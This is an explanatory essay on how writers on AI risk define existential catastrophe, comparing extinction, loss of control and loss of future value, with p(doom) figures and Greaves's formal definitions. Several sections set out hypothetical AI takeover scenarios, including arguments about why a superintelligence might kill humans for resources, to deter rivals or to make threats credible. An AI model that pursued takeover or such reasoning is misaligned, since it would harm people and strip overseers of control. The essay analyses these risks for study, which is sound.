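# How writers on AI risk define existential catastrophe, and whether the definition changes priorities

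## What "existential catastrophe" has been taken to mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Human extinction is the clearest case, but most academic writers also count events that leave people alive with no hope of a good future. An existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. Philosophers have listed advanced artificial intelligence among the possible causes since the early 2000s, alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. Writers on AI still disagree about which outcomes the term covers. Some mean the death of every human being. Others mean the loss of most of the future's value, a permanent loss of human control, or permanent rule by a few people who command AI systems.

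The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026, when several researchers described the danger within two days of each other. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most mental work, and called the risk from present models low.

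Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

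These are three different claims. Hubinger's percentage is for an outcome with no survivors. Marks's outcome, "extinction or something similarly bad", is broader. He did not say what would be as bad as extinction, though a world of permanent misery or subjection is an obvious candidate. Since Marks's outcome includes extinction, nobody can consistently give it a lower probability than Hubinger's over the same period. Marks gave no probability himself. Like Coxon, he was reporting what AI developers believe.

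Christiano treats loss of control as the central event and the deaths of most people, rather than all, as a possible consequence. If AI systems took irreversible control of the world and every human survived, that would be the loss of control Christiano describes but not the extinction Hubinger describes. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, for example if a terrorist used an AI that stayed under human control to design a disease that killed everyone.

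The chance of extinction through loss of control is the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if that happens. Christiano put the first at 15% over three years but published no figure for the second, so his estimate is compatible with very different chances of extinction. If one loss of control in three killed everybody, the chance of extinction by that route would be 5% over the same period. If only one in thirty did, it would be 0.5%.

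Little of this appeared in news coverage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks accurately, but its headline fits only two of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted Marks on human extinction but left out his parenthesis. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) included Christiano's warning, although his statement doesn't mention extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest with a blog post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which presents a forecast about an accident as a threat.

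Other outlets moved in the opposite direction. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), published by the Associated Press, connected Coxon's resignation with AI's "potential to elude human control". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of "existential risks to humanity". Within two days, outlets had described one man's posts as a story about extinction, control or existential risk, and few readers could have known that the three differ. Those readers included politicians; the British radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former minister, had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

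### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

Bloom, Pace and colleagues, in the AI Alignment Forum entry *Existential risk*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal if it threatens one person, local if it threatens a group, and global if it threatens all of humankind and its successors. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims may be able to recover or cope, and "terminal" if they may not. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

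The second half of that definition was there from the start, and it does not require anyone to die. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. He calls a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade extremely horrible, but he does not count them as existential because humanity could eventually recover from them.

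Only one of the four classes in Bostrom's 2002 paper, "bangs", consists of sudden extinction. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that destroys humankind. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", a more advanced form of life emerges, but only within an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

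Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defining an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would permanently and drastically destroy "its potential for desirable future development". The added word "premature" means before technological maturity, when a civilization's productivity and control over nature approach the feasible maximum. A species that dies out after realizing a good part of its potential has therefore suffered no existential catastrophe. "Desirable", also added, introduces a value judgement. Whether humanity has died out or stopped developing is a question of fact, but judging whether a rich and technologically mature world has gone "dismally" wrong depends on what one thinks worth having, and Bostrom accepts that existential risk is "in part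 an evaluative notion".

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than *Homo sapiens*. He does not think it would necessarily be a catastrophe if people changed themselves into what biologists would call another species. He also discusses a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological minds. He classes that case as a flawed form of technological maturity rather than extinction, because intelligent life of a kind has carried on. By the same reasoning, an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilization would not clearly have caused "extinction" in the 2013 sense. It could still be an existential catastrophe, but only if that civilization was worth far less than the one people might have had. Hubinger's claim does not depend on this comparison.

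The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the shortest definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), he calls existential risks those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", so the catastrophe is the destruction itself. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which Ord explains that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. He gives humans a special place for reasons of responsibility, not because of whose lives count.

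Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome that becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilization is destroyed and the survivors never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization remains "intact, but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A new dark age does not qualify if people would one day emerge from it. This is the same test as Bostrom's, and it is very hard to apply because it requires knowing that nobody will ever repair a ruined or tyrannized world.

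Where Christiano's outcome, permanent loss of control, fits among these three depends on what follows it. It could lead to extinction or to a dystopia. If the AI systems in charge treated people well, it might lead to neither, and would then count as an existential catastrophe only on the view that humanity loses its potential when it loses control of its future. Permanent dictatorship by humans fits more easily. Bloom and colleagues give extinction and "permanent global totalitarianism" as their two examples of what an existential risk threatens. The philosopher Greaves surveys more formal versions of the broad definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including some that replace "potential" with the expected value of the future.

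Writers often use the looser term "global catastrophic risk" in place of all of these. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), use it for a risk that could "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". The damage need not be permanent, and humanity has recovered from wars and plagues that caused destruction on that scale. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but the risk of a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population and then ends is only a global catastrophic risk.

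An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, though people blur the two in ordinary speech. Bostrom (2009) kept them apart by calling the event an "existential disaster". A risk can be real even when the catastrophe is impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because nobody could then rule the disaster out and people have to decide based on what they know. In this sense, "AI is an existential risk" can be true even if no AI ever harms anyone, and it doesn't specify whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

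### What a p(doom) figure measures

People who work on AI often reduce all this to one number, p(doom), the probability they give to a disastrous outcome from AI. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Yet Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed the estimates of Hubinger, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei together under the heading of extinction. When Christiano's figures and that of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy are added, and the outcomes are written out, the estimates look less like probabilities of the same event.

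| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Christiano | 4%, rising to 15% | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | one year, three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", unspecified | none given |
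| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", unspecified | none given |

Two people with identical expectations could fill in different rows of this table. Someone might see a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15% chance that people survive but never regain any say over their future. That person would put the risk of extinction at 5%, but the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% if the term includes permanent loss of control.

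Matching numbers can mislead in the same way. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had studied the matter typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%, the same range Hinton gives for extinction by AI. But Bostrom's range covers every cause, runs to 2100 and includes futures in which nobody dies. Nolan similarly put Hubinger's figure next to a survey result about humans losing control of AI.

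The estimates also rest on different conditions. Christiano describes his percentages as "all-things-considered", so they should already allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the next three years. Someone with the same beliefs who assumes that it will be built should give a higher number. None of the figures comes from a model that anyone could check. Christiano says as much of his own, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Because the numbers are so rough, the difference between 10% and 15% is less informative than the difference between "all humans die" and "humans lose control".

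The gap between extinction and irreversible loss of control may not matter in practice, since people who fear either one could sign the same letter. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do, and the September statements are similar on that question. Marks had signed an open letter meant to slow AI development. Christiano asked for stronger safety measures, slower development where necessary, and international coordination.

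There is also reason to expect the definition to matter a good deal. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows this rule and changes the definition of existential catastrophe also changes their goal. Suppose a government proposed to put all advanced AI under the command of a small group of trusted officials. The plan might lower the chance that AI kills everyone while raising the chance that those officials, or their successors, rule forever. Someone who counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe has a reason to support the plan, while someone who also counts permanent dictatorship has to weigh one danger against the other and may well oppose it. The question is how often real decisions about AI involve this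 kind of tradeoff, and so whether the choice among these definitions changes what anyone should do and what people actually do.

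## Existential catastrophe as human extinction

The narrowest definition counts only human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Its main advantage is that people can apply it without agreeing on what a good future would be. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a nationalist may never agree on whether humanity has lost most of its potential, but they can agree on whether every human being has died. The definition is also easy to explain to voters and ministers, who are unlikely to know the academic literature.

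Critch and Krueger (2020), writing for computer scientists in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave "relative concreteness, and agreeability" as their reasons for concentrating on extinction rather than on global catastrophic risks in general. They thought discussions in their field go better when everyone has in mind one definite outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid, whereas thinking about the wider range of AI catastrophes takes a great deal of speculation. They still considered the other catastrophes important, and expected many of the principles for preventing extinction to help against those too.

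Greaves, who corresponded with Ord and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt, reports that both have also suggested that a definition free of value judgements might have advantages. For example, it might get the subject a hearing in scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. Greaves isn't convinced, because scientists can study a particular event in neutral terms even if the general concept that led them to it is evaluative. A neutral definition also doesn't remove disagreement about values, since people who agree on which events count as existential catastrophes can still disagree about how bad those events would be.

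Agreement that human extinction must be prevented can be enough for a public declaration, though it may not be for a seminar. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They didn't have to agree on what a good future would look like, or on how AI might kill everyone.

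The wording was narrow, but people soon used it more loosely. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote in The New York Times of a possible "existential threat to humanity". ControlAI, a campaign group, says in *Extinction from AI* that experts "really do mean that everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die". Yet one of its supporting quotations is Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome that some people might well survive. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more careful. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks of AI and treated the threat to human existence separately.

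The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, uses the extinction wording most consistently. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI is blunt on purpose, and its 2024 communications strategy argued that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman systems "will kill everyone, including their children". But a footnote to the strategy adds that never building such systems would be tragic and would "squander a great deal of potential". MIRI's staff therefore also care about the lost future in Bostrom's definition, although they focus on death when they talk to governments.

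Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, put the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't mean that extinction is certain. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would think the warning dishonest just because a brilliant doctor might save the friend and leave them paralyzed. They consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a hastily built superintelligence would kill everyone than keep people alive.

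The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist new to the subject, uses "x-risk" to mean the risk of extinction from AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had just joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, was setting up. Gowers joined because he didn't know how worried he should be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is a thousandth of the world's current population, so it doesn't depend on any theory of what the future is worth.

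Gowers's calculation depends on the number of deaths, so it gives almost the same answer for a disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves the rest to rebuild. It counts extinction only as the largest possible death toll. Writers who care about extinction in itself need a further reason to treat the last 1% differently.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events in which AI helps to kill "all or almost all" humans, so an event can count even if some people survive. They sort these events into five classes: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Every event fits at least one class, and if it fits several, they assign it to whichever comes first on their list. They borrow a rule from the law of homicide: if someone means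 to kill some people and nearly everyone dies, the killing still counts as intentional.

An AI system intends to kill in only one of the five classes. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and arguably more urgent to prevent. They do include a massacre that leaves a few thousand survivors, although humanity would not be extinct.

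### Greaves's two repairs

Greaves finds two faults in defining existential catastrophe as "the extinction of the human species". One is that it includes extinction at any time. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Extinction at that point would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the definition should cover only premature extinction.

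The other fault is that the definition counts any replacement of humans by successors as a catastrophe. Bostrom had already accepted that people might change into another species without catastrophe. Greaves extends the point to AI and even to some other species that took humanity's place. She argues that humans are special from an impartial point of view because of their intelligence and their sentience, the capacity to have experiences that go well or badly for them. If the successors have both, their arrival need not be a catastrophe. She also removes any reference to living on Earth, since people who had settled comfortably on other planets would not be extinct. Her improved version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

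This differs from Bostrom's wording by one important word, "sentient". If AI systems killed every human and then ran their own civilization, Greaves's version would count that as extinction only if the systems had no experiences. (She adds in a footnote that even unconscious machines might avert catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.) Greaves still classes the repaired definition as purely descriptive. But there is no agreed test for machine sentience, so people with the same values and the same information about those systems could disagree about whether extinction had happened. The repaired definition therefore lacks much of the concreteness that attracted Critch and Krueger.

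In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no objection in principle to strange successors and would welcome a future full of alien points of view. They doubt that a superintelligence would want such a future, because they think most possible minds place no value on variety. An AI of that kind would probably use up its region of the universe and prevent other civilizations from existing there. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept Greaves's second repair and still expect it to exclude very few AI takeovers from the definition of existential catastrophe.

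Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, addresses both faults without judging the successors. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he counts an event as extinction if an AI takeover results in every human being dead within 300 years. The deadline and the causal condition replace the word "premature". He excludes cases where people choose, with full information, to end the species or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. This definition is clumsier than Greaves's, but people could apply it without first settling which machines are conscious.

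Neither version avoids Greaves's main objection, that defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out other outcomes that seem about as bad. Her examples include unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny, which Ord also lists. She adds a case in which climate change permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support without making humanity end any sooner. She writes that existential risk researchers worry about such futures at least as much as about extinction, and need a term that includes them.

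Greaves also raises a doubt about agreeability, since people can agree that humanity has died out but disagree about whether that is a great loss. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and on that view it is unclear how much is lost when future generations never exist. Others give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without humanity. Greaves expects that many of these people would still regard permanent global tyranny as an enormous catastrophe.

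The doubt applies more strongly to extinction in general than to the kind AI researchers usually describe. If humanity died out through low birth rates, a philosopher might ask who had been harmed, whereas an AI that killed eight billion people would obviously have harmed them. But in that case people are agreeing about the killing rather than the extinction, as in Gowers's calculation, and they would agree almost as readily if a few million people escaped.

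A defender of the narrow definition can concede that permanent tyranny might be as bad as extinction but still want a different name for it. Greaves has "some sympathy" with this, since many events under the broad definition aren't obviously about the existence of anything. Reserving a word for extinction is fine as long as nobody concludes that other outcomes matter less. How much the narrow definition leaves out depends largely on what would happen to people after an AI takeover.

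### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the basic argument that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would still kill them. Whatever its goal, it could do more with more energy and matter. A common reply is that the AI would leave Earth alone because the sun and the asteroids have far more of both. Soares answers that the AI can use them all. It will use the biosphere as fuel if that yields more energy than it takes to collect, and it will also harvest the sun's energy, which would freeze anyone still living on Earth. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect".

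Soares's other argument is that people who have built one superintelligence may build another, which could be a real danger to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier for the first than monitoring them all indefinitely. He does not expect people to survive by being useful either. The horse population collapsed after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt that way about people would spare them, but Soares believes that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

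In a comment replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from growing faster. Industrial growth at the greatest possible rate would ruin Earth's climate, and keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI by about a month. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and argued that human societies would willingly spend much more than that on the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because the AI would gain so little by killing people, a very slight preference for or against keeping them alive is enough to decide whether they survive.

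Another commenter applied the same reasoning to the risk that people build a rival AI, and argued that an AI could prevent this without killing anyone. Guarding each person with several superintelligent AIs would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He was most worried about wars between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could decide the winner, so a system that slowed down to avoid damaging the climate might lose. He also thought a relatively weak AI might kill large numbers of people to make its threats believable, or because it had no other way to keep them from fighting back.

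Greenblatt estimates a roughly 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or expect a reward from someone else who does, such as an alien civilization it meets later. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade", a speculative kind of bargain between parties who never communicate but can predict what the other would do. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or never acts on such a low priority. He notes that human organizations are very bad at carrying out small priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their main business. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient.

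From there he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth after a takeover kills everyone. Violence during the takeover and an active wish to kill people each add about four or five percentage points, and he rounds the total chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected share of humanity killed, bringing it to about half.

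These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone. He later edited the comment to give about a 20% chance that more than 99% of people die, which is lower than the 25% his notes give for everyone dying. A reasonable margin of error for any of these figures is at least as large as the differences between them.

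The case for survival rests on the claim that an AI would care a little about humans, and one reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the probability of that no higher than 10–15%. The reader argued that developers would have to get a great deal of alignment right to make an AI value actual human beings rather than a distorted substitute, and that an AI aligned that well would probably not have taken over. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved copy, much as people who protect nature might reshape it to suit their own tastes, and he would not count that as survival.

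Christiano and Greenblatt have shown that keeping people alive would take only a small fraction of the resources an AI could eventually control. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but it is weaker evidence that people would probably live. A billionth of everything a superintelligence could ever reach might still be an entire galaxy. An AI that soon ran out of good uses for galaxies would lose little by giving one up, but an AI that always had a use for another would give it up only if it cared more about people than about whatever it could do there.

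Humans might also survive with little else preserved. Greenblatt writes that an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving Earth itself would take more resources than either.

### When the difference matters

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the facts, they lose almost nothing by talking only about extinction, because nearly every AI takeover would cause extinction and nearly any measure that prevented one would prevent the other. If Greenblatt's 25% estimate is closer to the truth, three in four takeovers would leave survivors, and the narrow definition excludes those. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a similar view. In the comments on MIRI's communications strategy, he put the probability of literal extinction below 50% and that of "something comparably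 bad" above 50%.

The definition can change which work looks worthwhile. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and one takeover in four kills everyone, so the chance of extinction by this route is 5%. One research program would halve the chance of a takeover. Another would leave that chance unchanged but halve the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Both would reduce the risk of extinction to 2.5%, so someone who counts only extinction should value them equally. Someone who regards every takeover as an existential catastrophe should much prefer the first program, which reduces existential risk by ten percentage points. On that view, the second program would not reduce existential risk at all, though it might save billions of lives. Soares thinks making an AI care enough to spare people is nearly as difficult as aligning it, so on his view the choice hardly arises.

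Greenblatt, however, thinks that the dispute about deaths shouldn't change most people's actions. Even if a takeover had a 10% rather than a 90% chance of causing extinction, people would still have lost their power, and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano agrees that the number makes little difference to his own priorities, because he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilization as well as about whether everyone dies. Both count more than extinction as a disaster. For somebody who counts only extinction, raising the chance from 10% to 90% makes a takeover nine times as bad in expectation.

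Soares shares their broad view. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he was not arguing with high confidence that people would be denied a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He wrote that the question "doesn't much matter" compared with what happens to the rest of the reachable universe. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if a takeover would probably leave people alive, telling them that they will almost certainly die is deceptive, as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares denied that his language was misleading, because he did expect people to die. He also doubted that most people, if they thought it over, would find that they cared mainly about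 pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

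## Existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's value

Suppose a totalitarian government takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano ruins farming for decades and everybody starves. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use this example in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* to argue that the catastrophe comes much earlier, with the takeover, because once the regime is secure, some disaster is bound to end human history eventually.

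The takeover is also an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because it permanently destroyed humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then suppose that people have a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to say that the takeover is no longer an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons as before to prevent it. But if it is one and people do escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the difficulty arises because Bostrom's wording treats potential as something humanity either has or has lost, when humanity could lose most of it and keep the rest.

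They therefore count an event as an existential catastrophe if it brings about "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability, and "value" means whatever people care about. Greaves makes this idea exact by defining an existential catastrophe as anything about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. She then has to choose whether to measure an event by how bad it turns out to be or by how bad it could be expected to be.

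### Value lost in fact

The simplest version defines an existential catastrophe by what actually happens, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves considers this definition reasonable, although people living under a tyranny could never be certain that it applied to their situation. If the regime collapsed after ten years, historians would have to say that no existential catastrophe had happened. They could still say that there had been a serious existential risk, as Bostrom does of the first atomic test.

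Trivial causes are more awkward for the simple definition. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road changes, through a chain of accidents, which people later exist, and that after a century this leads to a permanent global tyranny. On that definition, the good deed was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless. Refusing to help could just as easily have led to the tyranny, so nobody has a reason to stop helping people across roads.

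One way to exclude the good deed is to count only the harm in the event itself. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, for example, was a catastrophe partly because people include the deaths in what they mean by the tsunami. But this rule would also exclude standard examples of existential catastrophe, such as extinction and permanent tyranny, because nearly all the value lost would have come afterwards. Another way is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement may as well define existential catastrophe by expected value.

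### Expected value lost

Greaves's condition compares an event, C, with the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, X. C is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(X)]

EV(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence. EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if sudden extinction, X, happened. The threshold α is a large fraction, such as 90%. C counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than that fraction of the expected value that sudden extinction would destroy.

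Because the extinction in the comparison is painless, the comparison measures only the loss of the future. Taking the difference between EV(now) and EV(X) also avoids having to decide what counts as zero value. If happy aliens in a distant galaxy would add 1,000 units of value whether or not humanity survived, they would add 1,000 to both EV(now) and EV(X), leaving the difference unchanged.

Greaves tests definitions of this kind on a case she calls "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global dictatorship has the technology to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a future under the dictatorship 5, and that people were certain of a good future before the takeover. The takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 5.95 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 5).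 That loss of 94.05 is about 94% of the loss from extinction. With α at 90%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, even if people later escape. On the simpler definition, it is only 99% likely to be one.

The loss can also exceed 100%. If the dictators turned the world into a torture chamber worth −200 and nobody could escape, the takeover would be three times as bad as extinction.

These results depend heavily on how good the future looked beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that anyone who defines existential catastrophe by a fall in expected value needs a view about the future's expected value today. Suppose that before the takeover there was a 95% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 5, and only a 5% chance of a good future. The takeover then lowers the expected value from 9.75 to 5.95. That is a loss of 39%,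 so the takeover would not qualify even with α at 50%. Even if a pessimist and an optimist agreed about everything that would happen after a takeover, only the optimist could call it an existential catastrophe.

Greaves limits this problem by using "evidential" probabilities, meaning those that the available evidence supports, regardless of what people believe. Someone who becomes gloomy about humanity after a bad day doesn't change these probabilities. But if the evidence supported pessimism, the takeover in this example would still not count as an existential catastrophe. This is a strange result, because stronger evidence that tyranny was likely would weaken the case for calling its arrival an existential catastrophe.

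### Why "potential" cannot mean the best case

Most writers follow Bostrom and Ord in speaking of lost potential instead. Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential, but in an endnote to *The Precipice* he suggests two possibilities. One is the value of the best future still open to humanity. By this measure, humanity loses no potential in Greaves's dictatorship. People might escape, so the best future still open to them is worth 100, the same as before the takeover.

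Greaves adds that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was. Carlsmith similarly points out that a totalitarian regime could create a wonderful future if it wanted to, in the same sense that he could jump out of a window, but that neither event is at all likely just because it is possible. Defenders of the best-case reading could count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, and once probabilities matter, it is natural to go back to expected value.

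Ord also suggests using the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that this measure excludes the cases people worry about. The dictators are human too, and the best policy for humanity would presumably include their giving up power, so their takeover would barely reduce that expected value.

Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same thing as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so. But equating the two may miss a distinction, because people can waste their potential without losing it. Convergence Analysis asked what to say if humanity did the same. If it was clear from the start that humanity would squander its opportunities, the expected value was always low and no event reduced it, so there would have been no existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense.

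### Learning about a catastrophe

Greaves uses a case she calls "secret lock-in" to show that it is not obvious what the expected value of the future "if C happened" means. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this.

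Suppose that, on the public evidence, there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent and an 80% chance that people will recover a good future. With the same values as before, the expected value is 81. Then somebody leaks proof that the regime is permanent, and the expected value drops to 5, a loss of 94%. The leak therefore seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. But the catastrophe happened years earlier, when the regime became permanent, and the leak only revealed it.

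The result comes from conditioning, the standard operation of adding C to the evidence and asking what is then likely to be true. Proof of a permanent dictatorship is strong evidence that one exists, so conditioning on the leak lowers the expected value of the future. Carlsmith gives an odder example, in which people learn that the universe is much smaller than they thought. The expected value of the future falls because there are fewer worlds to settle, but nothing terrible has happened to humanity.

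Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, a way of working out what C would cause. For each way the world might be, one keeps the past fixed and works out what would follow if C happened. The leak reveals the truth in the 20% of cases where the regime is permanent, but in the other 80% the regime can still fall, so the supposed proof must be misleading. Unless the leak itself discourages the resistance, the expected value stays at 81 and the leak is not a catastrophe.

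She takes the idea from the debate over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the prize is there, but can't cause it to be there. People who take both boxes for that reason are reasoning by imaging, while those who take one can defend their choice by conditioning.

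Greaves admits that someone could accept the odd verdict about the leak, because it would not obviously lead anyone to waste effort. People can't make bad news less likely just by investigating, unless they also make good news less likely. Still, a government might try to suppress evidence of a catastrophe in the mistaken belief that it was preventing one.

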